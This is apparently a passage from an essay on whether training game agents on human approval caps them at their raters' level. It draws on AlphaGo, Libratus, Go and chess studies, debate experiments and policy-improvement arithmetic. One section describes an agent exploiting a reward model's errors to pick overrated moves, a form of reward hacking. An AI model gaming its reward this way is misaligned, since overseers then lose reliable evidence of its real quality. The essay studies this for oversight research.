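If raters see both versions, and 60 out of 100 prefer the sacrifice to a safe move each time because they like the look of the attack, the Bradley-Terry formula puts the sacrifice 0.41 ahead in both positions. The agent would then learn to play it in both, though it is an excellent move in one and loses the game in the other. Search would catch a sacrifice that fails within a few moves, but this one works slowly, and its benefit may appear well beyond the depth of the search, so the agent would depend on the raters'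 opinion of the resulting position. Raters who had watched AlphaZero win this way might also begin to trust sacrifices by a weaker program that cannot follow them up.

### Libratus's overbets

Experts had roughly the opposite objection to some successful poker bets, which seemed reckless to them. In no-limit Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards and shares up to five public ones with the opponent. Players bet in up to four rounds and can risk everything they have at any point. The pot is the money already bet, and an overbet is a bet much larger than the pot.

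In January 2017, Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus played 120,000 hands of poker against four professionals who specialize in the two-player game (*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*). It won by about $1.77 million in play money, or $14.70 a hand, with a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory opening bets) of $100. If the hands are treated as independent, a margin that large would arise by luck in about 2 of every 10,000 such matches.

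People typically bet between half the pot and the whole pot. Libratus bet anything from a tenth of the pot to twenty times the pot, according to Sandholm and Brown's *Science AMA Series* (2017), a question-and-answer session on Reddit. Engadget's *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017) quotes Tuomas Sandholm as saying that players typically consider such sizes "really bad moves". Sandholm says he is not a poker professional, so this is a developer's report of expert opinion.

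Noam Brown, in an explanation reprinted by Dharna and colleagues, says that bad players often bet everything for no reason, so good players came to associate overbets with bad play and ignored them. In the match against Libratus, a professional holding the second-best possible hand might face a bet of many times the pot and spend five minutes deciding whether it was a bluff. Afterwards, the professionals said they would use overbets more, and such bets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games. Raters judging overbets before 2017 would probably have marked many of them down.

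Dislike of risk can have the same effect even when an expert thinks a strategy works. Dharna and colleagues also quote Markus Zijlstra, an expert at Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and war. He suspects he would do better on average if he copied an opening from a program called Diplodocus, but he doesn't play the full version because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in. A rater with his preferences would teach an agent to accept a lower average in return for steadier results.

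### Why one hand cannot show that a bet was right

Someone can in principle judge a chess move from the board alone, but in poker, as Brown and Sandholm put it, the value of an action depends on the probability that the player takes it. In a simplified example, Libratus bets $2,000 into a $100 pot on the last round. Its opponent has a middling hand that beats every bluff and loses to every strong hand.

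The opponent must pay $2,000 to call, and wins $2,100 if Libratus is bluffing. If the bluffs make up a share q of these bets, calling breaks even when

q × 2,100 = (1 − q) × 2,000

which gives q = 2,000 / 4,100, or about 49%. At that rate, Libratus wins $100 on average whether its opponent calls or folds. If 70% of its bets are bluffs, the opponent should always call and will gain $870 each time. If it never bluffs, the opponent can always fold, and its weak hands win nothing.

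When Libratus bets $2,000 with worthless cards, a rater can't tell from that hand alone whether the bet is excellent or terrible, because that depends on what Libratus does with all the other cards it might have held. Seeing the result doesn't help, because the opponent may call and win the $2,000 even when Libratus bluffs at exactly the right rate. A rater who goes by the result would then mark down a correct play.

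The same arithmetic explains why overbets can be strong. When the bet equals the pot, bluffs can make up only a third of the bets. A player with 21 strong hands can therefore add ten or eleven bluffs at that size, but about 20 if the bet is twenty times the pot. Each extra bluff wins another $100 on average. This works only if the player bluffs in the right proportion, which a bad player who goes all in for no reason doesn't do.

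Libratus learned how often to take each action through self-play, without copying hands played by humans. Its algorithm tried the different actions at a decision, compared each one's result with the average, and kept a running total of how much better or worse each had done. Luck averaged out over a vast number of simulated hands. But the algorithm could choose only among the bet sizes it had been given, most of which came from earlier programs. Self-play could not have found huge bets if the developers had thought them too silly to include.

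The professionals had far less evidence to work from. Every night they received a log of the cards Libratus had held, which an ordinary opponent would never reveal, but they still misread the program. Libratus was repairing weak spots in its own strategy, while some of them thought it was adapting to their individual styles. After a good sixth day, they agreed to reraise every hand. They lost heavily, which they attributed partly to bad luck. Daniel McAulay, one of the four, said that without the statistics he normally has on screen when he plays online, he couldn't tell whether he was being paranoid.

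### The same bets from a program that lost

Brown and Sandholm had built an earlier program, Claudico, with Sam Ganzfried. In 2015 it played 80,000 hands against four professionals and lost by $732,713. It also made huge overbets. Doug Polk, one of its opponents, said that no human player would risk $19,000 for a pot of $700, according to *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015).

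Two years later, bets like these were part of a winning strategy. They may have been good in 2015 as well, in a program that lost money elsewhere, or Claudico may have got the proportions wrong. The match doesn't show which explanation is right. Carnegie Mellon, where the developers worked, called the result a statistical tie, while Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, called it a relatively decisive win for the humans. The humans' lead was significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes the result as on the very edge of statistical significance.

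That result implies that a typical hand swung by roughly 15 big blinds either way. If a type of bet came up once in a hundred hands, or 1,200 times in the Libratus match, its average value would still be uncertain by about 0.4 big blinds, which is more than Libratus's entire advantage of 0.147 big blinds a hand. The uncertainty would be even greater for overbets because they are for larger amounts. The match therefore shows that the strategy as a whole was strong, but it cannot show that the overbets made it strong.

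Claudico's other odd habits had mixed results. It opened nearly a tenth of its hands by limping, which means matching the big blind instead of raising. Ganzfried quotes a popular strategy book that calls this a losing play and a sign of a bad player. Yet the professionals' own analysis suggested that Claudico had made money on those hands.

In another hand, Claudico folded an ace and a four of the same suit after putting in more than half of its chips. Posters on a poker forum correctly singled this out as a weakness. Claudico needed to win only about 25% of the time for a call to be profitable, and it would have won about 33% of the time against the cards its opponent held. It folded because it could handle only certain bet sizes and had rounded the opponent's raise down to a smaller one, so it acted as if it had put in about 7,000 chips when it had put in almost 10,000. A rater who marked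 down the fold would have taught the program something useful.

### What famous examples can show

A single move that experts reject and that later proves good, such as move 37 or one of the backgammon openings that players have since revised, is enough to show that expert approval isn't a perfect guide. Showing how often experts are wrong takes many more cases, and those can't be chosen for being striking.

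Suppose experts doubt 50 of a program's moves over a long match, and 40 of those are bad. The experts are right four times out of five. But if people write only about the ten good moves, readers will see only the experts' ten mistakes. They would see the same number of mistakes if the experts had doubted 20 moves and been right only half the time.

The chess and poker examples went through several rounds of this kind of selection. DeepMind first published ten games from a hundred-game match. Sadler and Regan then chose games to illustrate themes in AlphaZero's play, including brilliant sacrifices. In poker, overbets became famous after Libratus won with them, while Claudico's fold with the ace and the four is known mainly to readers of Ganzfried's account of the program's mistakes.

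Measuring how often experts misjudge moves would require a sample chosen by a fixed rule, regardless of how odd the moves looked or who won. Experts would rate each move before seeing the continuation, and a much stronger program would then estimate how much each move gained or lost. The sample would need to include the dull moves that nobody writes about, because an agent trained on approval would play those most of the time.

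## How well strong players judge moves, and whether they learn to judge better

Several studies come close to the kind of sample that famous examples can't provide, but they have a strong program grade professionals' moves rather than asking experts to rate a program's moves. They therefore measure how well professionals choose moves, not how well they would rate someone else's moves.

### How often professionals and programs agree

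The simplest measure is how often a program's first choice is the move the professional played. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports this for AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned from self-play alone. After three days of training, its network's top-ranked move matched the professional's in 49.0% of positions. A larger network reached 51.3% after forty days.

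The developers also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in amateur games. It matched professionals' moves more often than AlphaGo Zero did, 54.3% of the time, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it after less than a day of training. AlphaGo Zero was also better at predicting which professional would win. Its mean squared error (the average squared gap between prediction and result) was 0.177, against 0.207 for the network trained on human games. Calling every position even would have given 0.25.

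In *A ceiling for human expertise*, Gavin Leech argues that even the best human Go player makes a suboptimal move at least half the time, because AlphaGo Zero plays far better than any human and disagrees with professionals on half of their moves. Go has simple rules and quick feedback, so he expects experts in more complex fields to do no better.

But a professional can disagree with the program without making a mistake. If every position had two equally good moves, and the professional and the program each picked one at random, they would agree half the time and neither would ever be wrong. Real games do have such ties. For example, the empty Go board is symmetrical, so an opening move in one corner is exactly as good as the matching move in any other, but a program that plays in the lower left will disagree with a professional who starts in the upper right.

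The comparison also used the network without search, while AlphaGo Zero's superhuman strength depends on both. Silver and colleagues give the final version an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, but only 3,055 when it plays the network's top-ranked move without search. The version that beat Fan Hui was rated slightly higher, at 3,144, so the professional was probably right in some of the disagreements. Another problem, which Leech himself raises, is that his argument treats the moves of a game as independent, although a move that prepares an attack may be good only if the player goes on to attack.

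### What a professional's moves cost

A better measure is how much a move reduces the player's chance of winning. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, had Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, analyze 1.36 million moves that Korean professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020. They define the cost of a move as

cost = V(position after the program's move) − V(position after the professional's move)

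where V is the program's estimate of the player's winning chance. If the program's move leaves a 55% chance and the professional's leaves 53%, the cost is two percentage points. A different move that is just as good costs nothing, and a slight inaccuracy counts for much less than a blunder. A match rate would treat all three as disagreements.

The average move lost 3.49 points, but half of the moves lost less than 1.68 and a quarter lost less than 0.39. The moves in the worst quarter each lost at least 4.51 points and together must have caused more than half of the total loss. Even if every other move had lost the maximum for its quarter, those moves would have contributed only (0.39 + 1.68 + 4.51) / 4, or about 1.65, of the 3.49 points. Professionals therefore play most of their moves well, and a minority of bad moves causes most of their lost winning chances.

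A game lasts 216 moves on average, so each player makes about 108 and gives away roughly 377 percentage points of winning chance. The total can exceed 100 because the opponent's mistakes keep restoring the player's chances. If the game starts even and the estimates are consistent, the loser gives away only about 50 points more than the winner. A player who avoided even a fifth of the usual losses would therefore have a large advantage, without needing any move that professionals would think strange.

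Players' average error per move is small in the opening, largest in the middle of the game and smaller again near the end. Shin, Kim and Kim suggest that moves become harder to judge as more stones interact, then easier as the number of plausible moves shrinks. If ratings follow the same pattern, those used to train an agent would be least accurate in the middle of the game, where the fighting is most complicated.

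A case of cheating suggests that the engine's grades also contain some error. In September 2020, a 13-year-old professional secretly used a program in an online tournament game, and she confessed two months later. Her first 50 moves in that game lost 1.02 points on average, against 2.35 in her other games. The median loss hardly changed, from 0.75 to 0.60, so the program helped her mainly by preventing large mistakes. Her average loss stayed above zero, perhaps because she ignored some of the program's suggestions or because Leela Zero disagreed with them. If strong programs disagree by this much, some of the loss that Leela Zero assigns to honest professionals isn't human error.

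*On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) describes programs such as Maia, which predict what players of a given level would choose, as another baseline for detecting cheats. These programs can show that a move is unusual for a human, but not whether it is good or bad.

### Professional play after AlphaGo

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo to grade more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, covering the first 60 moves of each game. About 40% matched KataGo's choice. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when programs overtook the best humans.

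They also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in the database. Before the strong programs appeared, these novel moves were about 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, which reduced the difference to less than a tenth of a point.

Before 2016, professionals who distrusted unfamiliar moves were therefore right on average, at least about moves by other professionals. The same distrust would have misled them about some of AlphaGo's moves, because AlphaGo had played millions of games against itself, which gave its new moves a much stronger basis than a professional's.

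Players evidently learned something they could apply to new positions, rather than only memorizing the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested for memorization by looking only at the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and these had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, although 99% of openings are already new by move 21. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's line had improved as well. However, the study compares periods, so it can't rule out the effect of other changes in how professionals train.

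The timing suggests that professionals learned more from using a Go program themselves than from studying AlphaGo's moves. Shin, Kim and Kim found that professionals' moves barely improved between March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee, and October 2017, even though players could study AlphaGo's moves and knew that it had won. Their moves clearly improved only after the release of Leela Zero, which let them try an alternative in any position and see the program's reply and its estimate of the winning chances. Players whose military service kept them away from such programs showed no improvement. They may also have had less time to practice, so they are an imperfect comparison group.

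The gain came mostly in the first 50 moves, with no visible improvement in moves 51 to 140. Opening positions resemble one another, so a lesson from one game can help in the next, but middle-game positions vary much more. Professionals also lose the most in the middle game, so raters who had studied with an engine would still judge moves worst there.

In the interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues, Silver says that players now find the idea behind move 37 reasonable. In training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that human players had developed over thousands of years, then replaced some with its own, which Silver says have become the norm in top-level competition. Expert ratings collected in 2015 would have discouraged an agent from playing some moves that experts now recommend to their students.

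### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero's ideas

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* tested directly whether elite chess players could learn from a program. The researchers searched AlphaZero's network for concepts, meaning patterns in its internal calculations that lead to a particular kind of plan. They kept the concepts that were rare in human games and that another program could learn, then chose positions that illustrated each one.

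Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. They first chose a move in each of 12 or 16 positions. Next, they saw the same positions with the line that AlphaZero had calculated. Finally, they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it was AlphaZero's choice. The published percentages correspond to these scores:

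| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's lines | Afterwards, in new positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 of 52 correct (25%) to 24 of 52 (46%). That is a large gain from looking at a dozen or so examples, but the numbers are small, and the fourth player improved by only one position. No control group solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so the second set may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have realized that the expected answers were unconventional and become more willing to choose odd moves.

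Some of the grandmasters' failures are more informative about rating than their scores are. In the final phase, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but didn't trust it enough to choose it. They might have approved of the move if the program had played it and they had been asked to rate it.

AlphaZero, playing White with less material, chose to advance a pawn on the edge of the board. Another grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could bring a rook to c5 and try to keep the extra material. AlphaZero's search had covered the same reply, but it evaluated the rook as badly placed there and kept pushing the pawn. This is much clearer evidence than the reactions to move 37, because the grandmaster rejected a specific good move without knowing how play would continue. A rater with the same opinion would have trained an agent to avoid that move.

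The grandmasters' comments after seeing AlphaZero's lines were mostly appreciative. In one position, a grandmaster had suggested a pawn advance, while AlphaZero preferred a quiet queen move. The grandmaster then explained that the queen move stopped a black knight from reaching a strong square, protected a pawn and supported a later advance on the other side, which they called "not natural". These are good chess reasons, so the grandmaster had learned more than which answer was correct. But the grandmasters knew the moves were AlphaZero's, and they might have been less generous if the researchers had attributed them to a club player.

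### Advisers who may be lying

AlphaZero's lines came from a search for the best play. Judging moves is harder for a weaker player who has to choose between conflicting recommendations, some of them meant to mislead. Hobbyists tested this in two online chess games. In each, three stronger players advised a weaker one. One adviser was honest, and the other two wanted the player to lose.

The first player beat a computer opponent but thought one of the liars was 70% likely to be honest. The player had rejected a pawn sacrifice because it looked suspicious, though the honest adviser thought it was winning. The honest adviser also once recommended a poor queen move, while a liar argued for the better one. The liars had given good advice early on to gain trust, and the player benefited from it.

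The second player was new to chess and had much stronger advisers. Late in the game, one of the liars suggested capturing a rook, and the honest adviser called this a horrible blunder. Short of time, the player took the rook, lost the queen and was eventually checkmated. The player couldn't follow more than a move or two of analysis, so the advisers had to argue from general principles, and false arguments of that kind can sound as good as true ones. Two games are too few to show how often this happens, and confusion about chess notation contributed to the second defeat.

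Choosing between stronger advisers can work well when none of them is lying. In freestyle chess, humans play with the help of computer programs, and *Playing Chess With the Devil* describes how a human could choose when the programs disagreed. A statistical analysis mentioned in the post found that such teams made better moves. We can't tell from this how much the human added, because a team with several programs also has more computing power and more candidate moves to consider.

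Researchers have studied the same problem outside games through debates, in which two advisers argue for different answers and a less informed judge decides. *AI safety via debate* (2018) introduced the idea, and its central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The evidence is mixed. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) recounts that Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from debate for judges answering questions about a story, but that a later experiment with questions from the same collection found a benefit. Judges in the later experiment couldn't read the story at all, but they could question the debaters and decide when to stop.

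In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people judged debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate made them more accurate, especially those who were less confident at first. The results for weaker language models ranged from clear improvements to declines. A Go rater might benefit in the same way from hearing two strong players argue over a strange move, provided the rater could follow the variations.

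An adviser can also gain influence without being reliable. In *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021) had an honest adviser compete with one who used disinformation strategically. The strategic adviser had more influence on individuals, on pairs who could talk to each other and on majority groups. An adviser's influence over raters is therefore weak evidence that its advice is good.

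### How results get into the ratings

A rater can improve by seeing how the game continued, by learning from a stronger player or program, or by knowing who won. Each of these lets game results influence the approval reward, which makes it more like outcome reward.

A rater who has seen the fight around a move play out can report some of the move's consequences, but by then the position also depends on the moves played since. A bad move gets undeserved credit if the opponent then blunders, as happened with Lee's wedge in game 4. The grandmasters avoided much of this problem because AlphaZero's line contained strong moves for both sides. But the line was strong because AlphaZero had learned from the results of millions of games.

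Teaching has a more lasting effect, because the rater can apply the lesson to other positions without seeing how they continue. A professional who has studied with Leela Zero for years uses some of what they learned from it in every rating. An agent trained on this professional's approval could then learn moves that no human would have approved in 2015, but it would be learning indirectly from the game results that trained Leela Zero. This also requires a strong program to exist already, so the raters of the first superhuman Go program could not have been taught this way.

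Knowing who won brings in the result most directly. How much it helps depends on how far the rater's own opinion gives way. Suppose the rater scores a move as

rating = (1 − w) × J + w × Z

where J is the rater's own judgment of the move, Z is 1 if the player won and 0 otherwise, and w is the weight the rater gives to the result. Over many games, the average of Z approaches the move's winning chance.

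In an invented example, a strange move has J = 0.40 and a winning chance of 55%, and a conventional one has J = 0.60 and a winning chance of 52%. The strange move gets the higher average rating only if 0.03w is greater than 0.20(1 − w), which requires w to be above 0.87, so the rater would have to base the rating almost entirely on the result. If the winning chances were 70% and 50% instead, any w above 0.5 would be enough.

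Ratings given after the result is known therefore correct prejudices that lose many games long before they correct those that lose few. A rater moderately influenced by the result would still discourage a move like AlphaGo's shoulder hit, which made little difference to its winning chances, but would learn to accept a strange move that won many more games. Giving the result more weight also adds noise to the ratings, because a single win is very weak evidence about one move among a hundred.

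### When raters defer to the program

Raters who have watched a program win may start to approve of whatever it does. Suppose a rater initially approves 80% of a program's good moves and 30% of its bad ones. An approval then multiplies the odds that a move is good by 80/30, or about 2.7. If the program keeps winning and the rater comes to approve 96% of the good moves and 90% of the bad ones, an approval multiplies the odds by only 1.07. Rejections are still informative, but they are now too rare for the agent to learn much from them. If the rater approves everything, all moves earn the same reward and the agent learns nothing.

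A rater who defers to a different, stronger engine does less harm, because the ratings then reflect that engine's evaluations. But the rater adds nothing to those evaluations, which developers could get directly from the engine.

Experiments outside games suggest that both high and low trust can lead people to misjudge advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that the more users trusted an AI assistant, the more they accepted its wrong advice (the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.78). Users who rated their trust at 9 or 10 accepted the most wrong advice, and those with trust below 5 were the most likely to reject good advice. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and colleagues found in experiments with more than 1,100 online workers that people's beliefs about how well humans and AI do a task affected whether they took the advice at all. As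 AlphaGo kept winning, Go experts may have moved within a week from rejecting its good moves towards accepting its bad ones.

The commentators' hesitation in game 4 may have been mild deference, but experts did criticize AlphaGo's blunders after Lee's wedge. Some of that criticism may have come after AlphaGo's position had collapsed, when the blunders were easy to criticize. Deferring to the program's own estimate would have been worse than guessing, because the estimate was badly wrong at the time. In game 5, AlphaGo's estimate seems to have made Fan more lenient towards its odd exchange.

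A program's choices can also lead an expert to recheck a judgment. One viewer of the match recalled that Redmond called a move in the corner big, AlphaGo ignored it, and Redmond later worked out that it was worth only about one point. He changed his mind because he had counted the points, which he could also have done in a game between two humans. A rater like this becomes more accurate by watching a strong program and can still object to its mistakes.

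Developers can test which kind of rater they have by hiding who played each move and including some that a strong engine scores as bad. If raters approve the bad moves as often as the good ones, their ratings are useless for training, however well they play.

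## Whether approval caps an agent at its raters' level

Raters who would reject a move like AlphaGo's move 37 might still train an agent that beats them, depending on what their ratings measure. A rater who calls a move good may mean that they would play it, or that they would expect to win from the resulting position. They may also be trying to estimate the chance of winning but misjudging it in the same direction as everyone else who learned the same rules of thumb.

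### If raters approve of what they would play

If a rater scores each move by how likely they would be to play it, the best-rated move is their usual move, and an agent that always picks it will never surprise them. Some training methods use human feedback this way by design. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, describes one called Advise, which treats each piece of feedback as a label for the right action and assumes that the trainer labels correctly with some fixed probability. If that probability is 60% and a move has collected five more approvals than rejections, the odds that it is right rise by a factor of (0.6/0.4)^5, or about 7.6. Occasional wrong labels do little harm as long as they are independent.

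The agent copies the rater's habits without the lapses, and that alone can make it stronger than the rater. Suppose the rater has good habits in 80 of 100 positions and finds the right move there 70% of the time. In the other 20, the rater has a bad habit and plays the same wrong move 70% of the time, and the right one otherwise. (These figures are invented, as are all others in this section without a named source.) The rater makes 24 mistakes in the first group and 14 in the second, 38 in all. The agent always follows the rater's habit, so it makes no mistakes in the first group and 20 in the second, which nearly halves the total.

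This way of reading a rating comes closest to the ceiling claim. More training won't remove the remaining 20 mistakes, and the agent can't learn a move that a human would play once in ten thousand times. But it describes good raters poorly, because they can recognize a strong move that they would not have played, as one grandmaster did with AlphaZero's quiet queen move.

### If ratings are true winning chances

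Suppose a rater gives each move the exact probability that they would win if they took over the game right after it. They would have to know their own play perfectly, including their future mistakes. An agent that always chose the highest-rated move would then be at least as strong as the rater, even though every rating describes the rater's own level of play.

This follows from the policy improvement theorem, a basic result in reinforcement learning. Call the rater's policy π and the agent's policy π′. Let v_π(s) be the chance of winning from position s if the rater plays the rest of the game, and q_π(s, a) the chance if someone first plays the move a and the rater then takes over. In the form given by *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the theorem is:

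if q_π(s, π′(s)) ≥ v_π(s) in every position s, then v_π′(s) ≥ v_π(s) in every position s.

Our agent meets the condition automatically, because the rater's chance v_π(s) is an average over the moves the rater might play, and the agent takes the move with the highest chance, which can't be below that average.

The proof is short if the opponent is fixed, meaning that in any given position the opponent chooses among the replies with the same probabilities, whoever is playing on the other side. Let W_k be the chance of winning when the agent plays the first k moves and the rater plays the rest. W_0 is the rater's own chance. Now hand one more move to the agent. The first k moves are the same as before, so the game reaches the same positions with the same probabilities. In each of them the agent picks the move from which the rater is most likely to win, so the rater, taking over one move later,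 wins at least as often. Therefore W_(k+1) ≥ W_k, and in a game where the player makes at most N moves,

W_0 ≤ W_1 ≤ … ≤ W_N.

W_N is the chance of winning when the agent plays every move, which completes the proof.

By the same steps, the agent's total advantage, W_N − W_0, is the sum of what its choices gain over the rater's at each move. If each of 100 moves gains 0.2 percentage points on average, a rater who wins half of their games against this opponent will produce an agent that wins 70%. If the rater always plays the best-rated move, the agent gains nothing. The theorem guarantees only that the agent won't be weaker than the rater, and only against the opponent for whom the chances were calculated. For example, Lee's wedge in game 4 would have deserved a high rating against AlphaGo and a lower one against an opponent who would have found L10.

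### Why the improvement stops after one round

Black can play a quiet move or sacrifice two stones. The rater would win 50% of the time after the quiet move and 45% after the sacrifice, because they would follow the sacrifice with a cautious move. A bolder follow-up would raise the 45% to 70%. The rater would never think of that follow-up, but they would rate it correctly if they saw it.

The agent learns the bold follow-up from the ratings, since 70% beats 45%, but it never reaches the position where it could play it. One move earlier, the ratings still give the sacrifice 45%, the rater's own chance of winning, so the agent chooses the quiet move. Further training on the same ratings changes nothing, because the agent already picks the best-rated move in every position.

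For the agent to improve further, somebody has to rate the positions again, this time by the agent's own chance of winning. That chance is at least 70% after the sacrifice, and an agent with the new ratings plays the sacrifice. Training on results updates the ratings continually, because the results come from games that the current version of the program plays. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that a learner that repeatedly evaluates and improves its policy stops only when the policy is optimal.

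Search partly gets around the problem. *Beyond the One Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) analyzes agents that look several steps ahead and apply the old values only at the last step. In the example, an agent that looks as far as Black's next move will find the sacrifice using the rater's original ratings. But if the agent has no compact way, such as a neural network, to store its improved policy, each further round of improvement needs a deeper search than the last, as *Algorithms and Bounds for Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration* (2008) points out.

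Even if people renewed their ratings as the agent improved, they would have to know about the bold follow-up to say what the sacrifice is worth in a stronger player's hands, and that is exactly the sort of move they don't find. The further ahead the agent gets, the harder this becomes. Raters do seem to take the learner into account. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) found that whether human trainers approve of an action depends on how the learner currently behaves, but that isn't the same as estimating the learner's chance of winning.

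The rater can't be expected to know even their own chances exactly. They could estimate them by playing on from each position many times, but measuring the difference between two moves with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 5,000 games from each. That would be outcome reward, with a human playing the games. Actual ratings are estimates, and the theorem doesn't cover estimates that are wrong.

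### When most raters make the same mistake

A more realistic description of a rating has three parts:

rating = V + b + e

V is the true chance of winning, b is the shared bias, and e is the individual noise, which differs from one rater to the next and averages zero. If e has a standard deviation of σ, the noise in the average of n independent ratings has a standard deviation of σ/√n. Averaging a hundred ratings therefore cuts the noise to a tenth but leaves the bias unchanged.

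In the following position, the third move is the best and the raters as a group think it is the worst.

| | True chance of winning | Raters' average estimate | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move | 0.50 | 0.51 | +0.01 |
| Second move | 0.52 | 0.55 | +0.03 |
| Third move | 0.56 | 0.42 | −0.14 |

Suppose the individual noise has a standard deviation of 0.10. Raters score the third move 0.13 below the second on average, and the noise in the difference between two ratings has a standard deviation of 0.10 × √2, or about 0.14. The gap is therefore 0.92 standard deviations, so a single rater prefers the third move about 18% of the time. The next table shows how that 18% changes as the developers hire more raters, and what would have happened if the same raters had no shared bias.

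| Raters averaged | Prefer the third move to the second, with the bias | Prefer it without the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 61% |
| 5 | 2% | 74% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 81% |
| 100 | practically never | 99.8% |

Adding raters therefore makes a move like move 37 more certain to be rejected. A developer who relied on one eccentric professional might have rewarded it.

In this position, the agent does very slightly better than its raters. A rater who followed their own noisy estimate would play the second move about 56% of the time, the first 35%, and the third just under 10%, for an average winning chance of 51.7%. The agent always plays the second move and gets 52%. It misses the best move, which a rater occasionally plays, but also avoids the worst one. Without the shared bias, it would always play the third move and get 56%, against 53.5% for a single rater. So the bias removes nearly all of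 the agent's potential advantage here.

A larger bias can make the agent worse than a single rater. If the second move were really worth only 40% and the raters still put it at 55%, the agent would play it every time and average 40%, while a single rater would average 45% because they choose inconsistently and would sometimes play the better move. An agent trained on averaged opinion falls below an individual rater when the group's favourite move is worse than the mixture of moves its members would actually play. Whether the agent does worse over a whole game depends on how these losses compare with its gains in other positions.

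### How much a shared bias can cost

There is a simple limit on the loss from a single move. Let a* be the best move and a the one that the agent picks after the noise has been averaged away. The agent picked a because its rating was at least as high:

V(a) + b(a) ≥ V(a*) + b(a*)

Rearranging gives

V(a*) − V(a) ≤ b(a) − b(a*)

so the loss can't exceed the gap between the largest and the smallest bias among the available moves. In the position above, the gap is 0.03 + 0.14 = 0.17, and the actual loss is 0.04. Only differences in bias matter. Raters who were ten points too gloomy about every one of Black's moves would train exactly the same agent as raters who were right.

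The limit is too loose to be useful for a full game. Even if the biases never differed by more than two points, it would allow a loss of 200 points of winning chance over a hundred moves. The typical loss is more informative. If shared bias made an agent reject five excellent moves a game, each losing it four points, the total would be 20 points. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but an agent that otherwise played like a professional and avoided a tenth of the professional's usual loss of about 377 points would lose about 38 fewer points, which more than offsets those 20. The professional would probably lose most of the 20 points as well, since people rarely play moves they and their colleagues disapprove of.

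Under this reading, then, the agent does have a ceiling, but it is above the level of any of its raters. With unlimited and perfectly consistent ratings, the agent would make all the mistakes its raters share and none of their individual ones. How far above the raters it would play depends on how much of human error is shared.

### Errors that no rater made

All of this assumed that the agent is trained on the raters' average opinion. In practice it is trained on a reward model's prediction of that opinion. If the agent learns to exploit the model's errors, as Karpathy feared, it can end up below its raters' level, even when those errors are small.

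Suppose a position has 200 legal moves, and the reward model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest of the 200 errors is on average about 2.7 standard deviations above zero, or 0.14. A move with a true winning chance of 40% would score 54% with that error, and may well be ranked first. An agent that searches a million positions will typically find an error of almost five standard deviations. Errors in a real network aren't independent, which can make the problem worse, because an agent that has found one overrated shape can steer towards it in game after game. The limit on the loss from one move still holds, but b now has to include the reward model's errors, and the gap between the largest and smallest errors can be very large.

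Developers usually guard against this by penalizing the agent for drifting away from its starting policy, which in Go would have learned from human games. This also penalizes good moves that humans rarely play. In the usual version, the penalty for a policy that always plays a certain move is β × ln(1/p), where p is the probability that the starting policy gave the move and β sets how strict the penalty is. With β at 0.01, the penalty is 0.007 for a move with a probability of one half and 0.092 for a move with a probability of one in ten thousand. Move 37, at one in ten thousand, would have started 0.085 behind the more likely move even if every rater had loved it.

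### Rating later positions instead

Search helps against bias when the raters misjudge a move but accurately judge the positions it leads to. If every estimate at the end of the search is within one point of the truth, and the program works backwards by assuming the best move for each side, its value for each candidate move is also within one point. The third move in the example would then score at least 55% and the second at most 53%, so the agent would play the third. The raters' 14-point bias against that move has no effect because the search uses estimates of the positions at its end, not the raters' opinion of the move itself.

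In an interview with David Lindner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, the podcast host Daniel Filan suggested that this happens often in Go (Filan, 2025). He said that some opening moves by programs looked wrong to people until they had played the position forward, often by ten moves in a game of around 200. Filan spoke as a keen follower of computer Go and gave no count of such cases, but his account fits how players came to accept some of AlphaGo's openings. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by combining very deep search with an evaluation that people had largely designed.

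Search can still pick out positions that the reward model overrates. Even with accurate values, looking further ahead doesn't always produce stronger play, though *Most Likely Sequence Generation for n-Grams, Transformers, HMMs, and Markov Chains* (2024) describes the known counterexamples as artificial and apparently rare in practice.

### MONA and the case for giving up such moves

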